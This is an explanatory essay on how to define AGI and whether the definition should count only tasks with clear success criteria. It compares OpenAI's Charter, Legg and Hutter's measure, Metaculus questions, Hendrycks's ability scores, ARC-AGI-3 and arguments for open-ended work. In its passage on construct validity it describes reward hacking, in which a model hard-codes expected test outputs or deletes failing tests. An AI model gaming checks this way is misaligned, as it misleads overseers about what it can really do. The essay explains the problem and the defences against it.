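# Should a definition of AGI count only tasks with clear success criteria, or open-ended work as well?

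## What makes a success criterion clear, and where AGI definitions need one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across a broad range of tasks. In September 2026, two executives said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Goldstuck, *AI is now superior to humans*). Within days, Jensen Huang, CEO of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

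The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term AGI became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. The same article includes two yardsticks that differ in how clearly they define success. The "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, a result anyone can check. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would, among other things, grease a car and play office politics, though two people in the same office may well disagree about who played politics well.

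According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, most of the field dropped physical work from the definition of AGI when robotics fell behind computing, narrowing the term to what a person can do at a computer and later to the economically valuable part of that. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some of the older definitions and has yet to arrive by others.

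### The five parts of a definition

Any definition of AGI based on what a system can do has five parts, stated or implied: the tasks that count, the rule for success on each task, the people the system is compared with, the method for combining results across tasks, and the threshold the combined result must reach.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This describes the tasks only broadly. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best in each trade. "Most" has to serve as both the method of combining results and the threshold, and it could mean most occupations, most working hours or most of the wage bill. The only success rule is the verb "outperform", and the definition doesn't specify who judges whether a system has done so. The Charter also requires autonomy, which Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6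 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains as doing the work without a human directing every action. This requirement restricts how the system works but doesn't define a good result.

Ethan Mollick's working definition, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is more specific. It covers intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, uses most human experts as the comparison, and again sets the threshold at "most". It too leaves the success rule open. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed six levels of AI performance but, as Scientific American points out, did not specify the tasks, how many of them make a system general, or how to set the human benchmark. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, by contrast, named ten tasks and would take success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality, according to the AGI Society.

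Whether to count only tasks with clear success criteria is a choice about the first two parts, the tasks and the way of marking them. Replacing the average worker with the top specialist, or raising "most" to "nearly all", makes the definition harder to meet but leaves both parts the same. Adding business strategy to a list of programming problems changes the tasks and also the marking, since a program can no longer do all of it. The two parts also constrain each other. If all scoring must be automatic, the definition has to leave out every task that no program can score. Including management means finding people who can judge it.

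The other three parts depend on this one. Showing that a system can do "most tasks" requires counting its successes, and that requires judging whether each attempt succeeded. So a definition that includes open-ended work needs a success criterion as much as any other, and the disagreement is over how clear the criterion has to be.

### Three questions that "open-ended" runs together

A clear-criteria task has a rule, fixed before the attempt, that lets a program or any competent grader reach the same verdict on success. Open-ended work has no such rule, so someone must judge its quality. People also use "open-ended" in several other senses. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, applies it to the set of requests a language model can take on. That sense concerns breadth, and a system could have that breadth even if every request had a clear success criterion.

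Three questions are often confused: whether the system has been told the goal, whether a rule determines if the attempt succeeded, and whether a grader can judge the result without considering how the system reached it. Four tasks show that the answers can differ for the same task.

| Task | Does the system receive the goal? | Does a rule settle the verdict? | Can a grader check the result, whatever the route? |
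|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing code until given tests pass | Yes | Yes | Yes, by running the tests |
| Playing an unfamiliar game whose goal only the scorer knows | No | Yes | Yes, from the state of the game |
| Proving an unsolved theorem | Yes | Yes, once experts agree on the formal statement | Yes, with a proof checker |
| Writing a market strategy | In outline | No | In part, and some of it only after months |

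Games are the most misleading case because they can feel open-ended to the player even when the success criterion is clear. In ARC-AGI-3, a game-based benchmark, the player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The designers fixed the winning condition in advance, so scoring doesn't depend on opinion. Hiding the goal makes the task harder, but it doesn't reproduce a common situation at work, in which nobody has defined the goal yet. Science News observed in 2025 that researchers had mostly tested models on discrete problems with known answers, whereas people often do not know what their problem is, whether it has a solution or how long it will take, and have to decide when to give up.

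A task can have a clear success criterion even when nobody knows how to complete it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with the help of Anthropic's model, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread, had been unproved since 1859, and there was no answer key. Other people could still check the proof within a day because Alpöge had written it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. A task with clear criteria therefore needs a way to recognise success, but not an answer known in advance.

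The second and third questions can also have different answers. The rules of chess determine in principle which moves in a given position preserve a win, but for most positions no grader can work out which moves those are. A definition of AGI that relies on clear criteria needs a yes to both questions.

Some of the criteria are clear even for the market strategy, which looks like purely open-ended work. Mollick told Claude Fable 5.2, a model that Anthropic released in November 2026, to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and settled on a service that tells equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before they go out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments for the first issues, and supplied a marketing plan and proposed prices. Mollick's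 two figures are rules that anyone with access to his accounts and calendar could apply after a year. Until then, a reader of the plan has to judge whether the idea is sound and the price sensible. If the business earns only $12,000 that year, it fails under the rule, even though the plan may have been good and the year bad.

Tasks with formal success criteria can also require judgement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions for accepting Alpöge's proof. Programs settled three, but the fourth, that the formal statement expresses the Riemann Hypothesis, depends on careful vetting by experts in Lean and number theory. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, applies a social criterion instead. It requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance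 among mathematicians. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, although the proof had already passed formal verification.

Whether a task has clear success criteria is a matter of degree. It depends at least on how much of what matters in the task the criteria cover and how often competent graders agree when they apply them. Researchers can measure the second as inter-rater agreement, the rate at which two judges reach the same verdict on the same work. Anyone who wants a definition of AGI to count only tasks with clear criteria has to judge how much coverage and how much agreement is enough.

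### Ways of reaching a verdict, from least judgement to most

The least demanding method is an answer key. Someone works out the correct answer beforehand, and a program compares the system's answer with it. The judgement all goes into writing the question and the key, so marking requires none. The method only works where the answer is short and somebody already knows it.

Program tests don't need a known solution. The grader runs the system's code on chosen inputs and checks whether the outputs are right, so any code that behaves correctly passes, however it is written. But the tests miss faults that appear only on other inputs. A formal proof check removes this limitation. Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, gives an example (de Moura, 2026, in *Lean*): a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, passed the library's test suite, and then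 proved the code correct for every possible input.

A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the proof mechanically, confirming from basic axioms that no step has a gap, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, reasoning that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. This made it possible to check some 17 million lines that no human could read through. Such a check gives stronger assurance than tests but takes more expertise to set up, since people must first agree that the formal statement expresses what they meant. For zlib, they must agree on what "correct" means for a compression library.

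A rubric is a written list of points that a judge, human or AI, uses to grade a piece of work. Grading this way involves judgement. A rubric for a market strategy might give points for naming the customers, justifying the price and dealing with the likeliest competitor. Its author decides what matters, and the judge decides whether a vague paragraph on competitors earns the point. Using a rubric makes judges more consistent in what they look at, but work earns no credit for merits the rubric's author didn't foresee, which is awkward when the work is valued for its originality.

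In a comparison by experts, people skilled in the trade see two results, ideally without knowing which came from a machine, and say which is better. They have no list of criteria to follow, so they can weigh anything they notice, including things they could not have written down in advance. The outcome is a win rate against a human's work, and it depends on which human did that work and which experts judged it.

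Client acceptance is easy to observe, because the person who ordered the work either takes it and pays or does not. But clients judge work by their own particular needs, including things an outside expert never sees, such as whether it arrived on time and survived two rounds of changes. Tests rarely measure this. GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, scores one-shot tasks, not whole jobs held over months, as Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes.

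A result in the market comes last, although profit is easy to measure. The same newsletter recounts a press report that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. Assessing a system's work from such a figure takes a great deal of judgement, because the figure sums up many buyers' choices and mixes the quality of the work with price, timing, rivals and luck. Developers still want this kind of evidence. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz in April 2026 that OpenAI was moving beyond benchmark tests and needed feedback from how people use its models in knowledge work.

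### Construct validity and reward hacking

A scoring method can give the same verdict every time and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Amelia Hardy, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Science News, "It's really hard to know that we're measuring [what] we care about."

The first ARC-AGI test, which François Chollet released in 2019, shows how a test could score every answer correctly without measuring what people think it measures. A model sees a few examples of coloured squares on a grid and has to complete a new grid in the same way. Chollet meant this to measure flexible reasoning, but José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València thought it might only measure how well a model recognises images. A model with enough computing power could also generate all the possible grids and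 select the one that fitted best, which turns a reasoning problem into a multiple-choice one.

Exams written for people raise a similar problem. An employer can learn something about a human candidate from a bar exam result because people who can answer the questions usually have other skills that the exam leaves out. We cannot assume that a machine that passes has those skills too. Mitchell argues in Scientific American that a machine's score does not show that it can do what a person with a similar score could do. Her remarks date from about 2024 and concern weaker models, but higher scores from newer models on the same exams do not answer her argument. Answering it would require separate evidence that the models can do the other tasks.

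Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the intended task. A model that must repair code until the tests pass might write code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, or it might delete the tests that fail. Developers train models partly by rewarding success on scored tasks, which strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, whether or not the developers intended it. A test with poor construct validity misleads even when nobody exploits it, but reward hacking can also spoil a test that used to work, because its scores stop reflecting real ability when a system finds an easier way to earn them.

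The checks on the Riemann proof included defences against this. A file of 17 million lines could in principle prove an easier statement labelled as the Riemann hypothesis, so the Lean and Mathlib communities isolated the accepted statement and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. They also ran the proof checkers on an inert export, so that any malicious code in the original files could not affect them. Methods that rely on judges have weak points too. A strategy paper can touch on every item in a rubric without containing a workable idea, and confident prose may persuade an expert who has twenty minutes to read it.

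## The case for counting only tasks with clear success criteria

When Brockman and Huang announced that AGI had arrived, nobody could prove them wrong, because neither had said what would disprove the claim. People who want to tie AGI to clear success criteria think being untestable is the worst fault a definition can have. A definition should separate systems that qualify from those that don't. Without a test for that, two people can agree on everything a model has done and still argue indefinitely about whether to call it AGI.

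Fixing the rule before the attempt also makes the threshold harder to move afterwards. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) recalls that people once regarded memory and arithmetic tasks as hallmarks of human intelligence, but stopped doing so once computers could do them easily. Anyone who wants to change a written threshold has to do so openly, whether they are a sceptic raising it after a system passes or a company lowering it after a system fails.

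Clear criteria also let outsiders check a result. Companies often report their own models' scores, and readers have more reason to believe those scores if a rival or a regulator could run the same test and would have to reach the same verdict.

Human judges may also fail to recognise quality beyond what they could produce or follow themselves. In a Turing test, judges converse by text and guess whether they are talking to a person or a machine. Legg and Hutter report that a human failed one because a judge thought "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". By contrast, checkmate can be verified even when no grandmaster can explain the moves that led to it, and the programs that checked the Riemann proof accepted millions of lines that no person could have read.

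### Legg and Hutter's formal measure

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of machine intelligence that did not depend on anyone's opinion. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, condensed them into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned that statement into a formula.

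The agent is anything that chooses actions, and the environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game. After each action the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A right guess earns a dollar and a wrong one earns nothing. Nobody needs to explain the aim to the player or judge how well it has played, because both can be worked out from the payments. Legg and Hutter borrowed the idea from animal research. A tester can't tell a rat the goal, or assume that a machine understands language, but can reward both for the right behaviour.

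The universal intelligence of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
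- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that the formula adds up the weighted rewards over every environment in E.

An expected reward of 0.8 in an environment that takes 5 bits to describe adds 0.8 × 1/32, or 0.025, to an agent's score. A perfect result in a 15-bit environment adds only 1/32,768, about 0.00003. This is why Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low despite its brilliant chess. Chess takes a long program to describe, so it has little weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing in any of the simpler environments. A crude program that remembers which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher.

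Success is clear in this measure because every environment in the sum includes a reward, but nobody can calculate the result. An environment's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes it. To confirm that a program is the shortest, one would have to run every shorter program and see whether it gives the same description. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can tell which ones. A longer search may therefore find a shorter program, but it can't prove that it is the shortest. The sum also runs over infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and explores whether an approximation could be used to test real programs in practice.

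José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test was an earlier, simpler test based on related ideas, and it was usable in practice. Test-takers give the next letter in a sequence such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). The test replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a version that accounts for running time, so a computer can calculate it. Each question has one answer with a clearly simpler explanation than the others, so marking requires no opinion. Legg and Hutter objected that the test-taker only predicts and never acts.

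The formal measure supports some parts of the case for clear criteria better than others. Its scores aren't capped at the level of a human judge, and the equation leaves little room for misreading. But it doesn't meet the demand for a test that can settle the matter, and Legg and Hutter, who devised it, rejected that demand. They compared intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore preferred to define intelligence as cleanly as possible and treat every practical test as an imperfect estimate of it.

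The measure also depends on two choices that the formula doesn't specify. The first is the computing language, or strictly the "reference machine", which affects the length of the shortest program. Legg and Hutter concede that a different machine can change which of two agents scores higher. The second is the reward. A chess win can simply earn one point, but including Minsky's office politics would require a program that turned a colleague's goodwill into a number, and the formula doesn't show how to write one. The formula can be applied only if somebody has already made success clear in every environment. It is therefore a precise statement of the position, but a weak argument against people who think that some important work has no such number.

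### The resolution criteria of Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a forecasting site, has a practical reason to want clear criteria. It asks people to predict when AGI will arrive, and it can't score their forecasts without a rule for deciding when that has happened. Of its two questions on this, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* has the easier list of tasks, which its author thought a typical college-educated person could complete. The tasks on the harder list only have to be within reach of at least some humans. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market on the site Manifold, copies its rules from the harder Metaculus question.

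| Question | What the system must do | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for typed conversation | Human judges |
| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Answer key |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Answer key, and the developer's records of the training data |
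| Weakly general | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | State of the game |
| First general | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions | Human judges, with Metaculus administrators judging the test's design |
| First general | Assemble a model Ferrari | Someone who inspects the model |
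| First general | Score at least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a broad set of exam questions | Answer key |
| First general | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems | Program tests |

Both lists require a single unified system. On the easier list, for example, the system must be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the video game. This requirement addresses Legg and Hutter's objection to giving machines IQ tests, which was that a bundle of special-purpose programs could pass them and be nearly useless at anything else. The requirement was still relevant in September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of the AGI claims for Astra. The AGI Society pointed out that a different and more capable internal model had generated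 the proof, so it was not evidence of what Astra could do. But the requirement also adds another matter of judgement, because someone has to decide whether an explanation of an SAT answer is good enough.

The conversation tests most obviously need judges, and their results depend on what those judges ask. A judge could identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse, and the model would fail for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. The SAT item has a clear pass mark, but outsiders can't check how many SAT exams a company included in its training data.

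Metaculus accepts either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute the result of the weakly general question, the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen in good faith decide it by majority vote. The most carefully itemised definition of its time can therefore still depend on the judgment of three people, but they decide only whether a particular system did the four listed things, which is a much narrower question than whether it is AGI.

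Setting fixed criteria did not keep the label from changing. The weakly general question, which forecasters have been answering since January 2020, was originally about "the first Artificial General Intelligence system". It is now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The same performance could therefore have counted as AGI under the old title but only as "weakly general" under the new one. Because the list of criteria is public, though, anyone can see that the label changed, which is much harder to see when a definition rests on a word like "outperform".

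### Ten abilities from the psychology of human intelligence

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose their tasks less arbitrarily. They define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To decide which abilities count, they took ten broad ones from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results. They gave each a weight of 10% and divided most into narrower abilities. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2% each. A system gets points for the parts it can do, and a total of 100% means AGI.

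| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

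The rise from 27% to 57% in the table doesn't depend on how impressed anyone was in 2023 or 2025, because both models were scored on the same fixed list of tasks. A fixed list also shows where the improvement came from. GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and nothing in storing new memories, where both models scored zero. The published scores stop with GPT-5, released in August 2025, so they don't describe the systems people were arguing about in September 2026.

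The total score is harder to interpret than the scores for each ability. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory storage would score 90%, though a person who could form no lasting memories would struggle in almost any job. Such a system would not qualify as AGI, which requires 100%, but the percentage alone makes it look close. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, so reacting and typing quickly counts for as much as reasoning.

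The definition specifies tasks but leaves the exact questions open. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset". Anyone can test a system by hand and add the best benchmarks available at the time. So a developer can't pass by training a model on a published set of questions. But two testers may use different questions and get different scores, which weakens the claim that anyone can rerun the test.

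People must also grade some of the answers. Any competent grader can mark "What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete?", but two history teachers might well give different marks to the same analysis of the goals of the civil rights movement, which is another sample item. Graders also have to judge clarity of thought and sentence structure in writing, and whether a synthetic voice sounds natural or robotic. Most of the tasks are small enough to keep such disagreements modest, partly because the definition excludes specialised professional know-how. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", so a full score would not directly predict whether a system could do anybody's job.

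### ARC-AGI-3, a test with a hidden goal

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is the best answer so far to the common complaint that clear criteria only suit problems somebody has already set out neatly. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The foundation built a small game studio to make games that test this. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, without words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has at most five keys, an undo action and a click.

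The player has to discover the goal, but a program can score the exploration just by detecting when the grid reaches the winning state and counting the actions used. Nobody has to judge whether the player explored well. The designers also checked that random moves would rarely solve a level, aiming for no more than once in 10,000 tries.

To set the human standard, the foundation brought members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and had ten people try each game. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their own. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so as many as eight out of ten people may have failed a particular game, and a typical person may not be able to solve them all. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who gave up don't lower the standard.

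The score for a level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. (The foundation's paper prints the cap inside the square, but *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, gives this form, and it fits the paper's statement that a level can earn at most 115%.) If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 100, it earns 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more: in a game with five, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. A cap then limits the score for the game to the weighted share of levels completed.

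These details affect what the score means. An AI that plays three of five levels as efficiently as the human baseline and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Another that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25%. Someone who wanted a system that finishes the task would prefer the second. The rule applies the same way to everyone, but it reflects the foundation's view that intelligence is efficiency.

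Efficiency here refers only to actions, so the AI can reason for any length of time between moves, at any cost, without losing points. Legg and Hutter similarly argued in 2007 that a definition of intelligence should not include limits on computing resources, though their measure does reward fast learning. A system that matches people only by spending much more than they do could therefore meet one definition of AGI and not another, even if both score equally strictly.

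### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference came from the harness, the software that links the model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model keep written notes between moves, but the model loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compresses long histories so they still fit.

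OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with retained reasoning and compression, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that many reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

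ARC Prize originally said that its official leaderboard would use no harness, on the grounds that a future AGI would not need special help with a new task. It had good reason to be wary. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% unaided and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had tuned on a few of the public games, while in another game it scored 0.0% either way. The Provider Adapter differs from that harness because its features serve long tasks of any kind. The people in the test centre also remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next. This makes 99.9% a reasonable figure for the comparison with people, and 62.7% the better one for comparing companies. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

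In the adapter, with reasoning effort at its maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The rule therefore captured performance above the human standard, although the cap keeps most of that margin out of the headline score. However, Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

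Clear criteria made the dispute over the two harnesses a much better argument than the one about whether AGI had arrived, even though ARC Prize changed its reporting policy after the fact. Both sides accepted the games, the winning states and the action counts, and disagreed only about one condition that can be described in a sentence. Readers who prefer the other condition can use the other number.

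Rerunning the test is harder than the case for clear criteria suggests. Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The foundation holds back 55 for testing leading models and another 55 for its prize competition, so that developers can't train on them. Independent researchers have to use the public games, as *Schema* (2026) did with their 183 levels. The public games are easier than the withheld ones, and a program that replays recorded human moves scores 100% on all of them. Competition entries run offline on one graphics processor for at most nine hours, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 under those conditions. An outsider who doubts Astra's 99.9% has to trust ARC Prize. Trusting a neutral body is easier to justify than trusting the company selling the model, but the outsider still can't check the score.

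### Judged items, disclaimers and necessary conditions

Even the strictest of these tests either need judges at some point or come with a warning from their makers. ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". When Astra nearly reached a full score, ARC Prize repeated that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't represent how open-ended the real world is. If the designers of the best clear-criteria test don't accept it as a definition of AGI, others have reason to doubt it too.

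The usual reply is that a test can rule out AGI even if it can't prove it. In March 2026 the leading models scored under 1% on games that people typically solved in about eight minutes. Anyone who claimed then that those models could learn anything a person can had to explain away that result. Judging the result took no panel of experts, and fans and critics of the models would have reached the same conclusion. A necessary condition like this is useful for policy and research, and it keeps some of the sillier claims from spreading.

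This reply works only if the condition really is necessary. A system that could run a hospital well but couldn't find its way through all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge would fail Metaculus's easier list, and most people would think the list was wrong. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, where Astra fell well short. If Astra fell short mostly because its reasoning was lost between moves, the Standard score is poor evidence that it lacks something people have.

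A necessary condition also can't establish that AGI has arrived. For that, someone has to declare a list of tasks sufficient. Metaculus does this because a forecasting question has to end, and Hendrycks and colleagues do it by treating a score of 100% as AGI. Both rely on judges for part of the list. Without the judged items, Metaculus's "weakly general" system would need only pronoun puzzles, school mathematics and one video game, which are weak grounds for calling it general.

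The alternative is to keep the judges but specify how many there are, what they see and how they vote. This produces a verdict on a definite day, which meets most of the demand for a usable definition. But it also gives up the principle that only a rule may decide. Someone who accepts a panel's verdict on a two-hour conversation needs another reason to reject one on a market strategy.

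## The case for including open-ended work

On this view, a definition of AGI should include tasks such as writing a market strategy, because employers pay people to do them. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, writes in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that the public takes AGI to mean computers that can do most or all knowledge work. People who understand the term that way want to know whether a machine could do their job, and much of that job has no clear success criteria.

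Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, describes his open-ended job in *I Do Not Think It Means What You Think It Means*. He meets people, listens to them, coaches them and tries to make a very small number of meaningful decisions. One of the problems he mentions is making simulations of molecules run much faster, which anyone could check with a clock. Another is understanding what a colleague wants to achieve well enough to help. No rule written beforehand could determine whether he had succeeded at that, and the colleague might not know for months.

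In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) explains how open-ended work differs from the tasks in most AI tests. Workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, and the goal can change halfway through. Colleagues may also disagree about whether the result is good.

Leaving out open-ended work changes what AGI refers to. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, explains why it makes sense to draw the line at the human level. An AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool, which makes its users more productive as other technologies have. An AI that can do almost everything people can would be more like an addition to the workforce, and could lead to explosive economic growth or to people losing power over their own affairs. A system that excelled at every task with a clear criterion but couldn't take over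 a project whose goal kept changing would still be a tool, so calling it AGI would lead people to expect the wrong consequences.

Open-ended work would still matter even if a definition of AGI covered fewer jobs. Todd mentions that an AI that was outstanding at scientific research and poor at most other jobs might still transform the economy. That possibility shortens the list of tasks that matter, but the list would still include choosing which question to study and deciding when to abandon it, which are open-ended tasks that someone has to judge.

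### Four definitions that include open-ended work

In a 2005 article quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. He expected some colleagues to call the test far too difficult, and answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" His sample of jobs includes dishwasher, roofer's helper, paralegal and marriage counsellor.

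In this passage, Nilsson doesn't say who decides whether a machine has done a job acceptably. A restaurant manager can judge a dishwasher's work, but a couple, a licensing board and a researcher who follows up five years later might all disagree about a marriage counsellor's. Nilsson also uses two different units. His employment test counts jobs, but in another passage, reproduced in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), he refers to "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". A system that could do only 80% of the tasks in every job would meet the second standard without being able to do any whole job. Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's goal anyway, because they thought human intelligence was too varied to measure comprehensively in fine detail.

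The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) suggests running the employment test with a standard list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a US commercial driving licence. Mila Staneva, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out that such exams come with standard marking criteria and that the pass mark shows the minimum skill a person needs to enter the occupation. But Ernest Davis, also writing for the OECD, shares Melanie Mitchell's doubt about judging machines by tests written for people. Relying on exams would also bring back the problem that the employment test was meant to avoid, because a counselling exam can have an answer key even though there is none for counselling a couple.

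OpenAI's Charter shares Nilsson's focus on paid work but raises the standard from acceptable performance to outperforming people. It names no judge. Todd reads it as a hiring decision: for almost any job, you would rather hire the AI than a person. That makes employers the judges, and employers also care about price, speed and trust, which "outperform" may or may not cover. Yet OpenAI attached a serious promise to the term. If another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and start helping, typically once that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Someone would have to decide what counts as success before estimating its probability, and the Charter doesn't say who. (OpenAI's contract with Microsoft needed a rule of its own.)

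In "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) criticise the Charter's definition for leaving out abilities with no well-defined economic value, such as artistic creativity. They also object that economic value seems to require deployment, and a capable system might earn nothing for legal or social reasons. Under their own definition, a "Competent" AGI performs at or above the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" AGI at or above the 90th, and an "Exceptional" AGI at or above the 99th. They think the Charter's definition corresponds best to "Exceptional", and many other definitions to "Competent".

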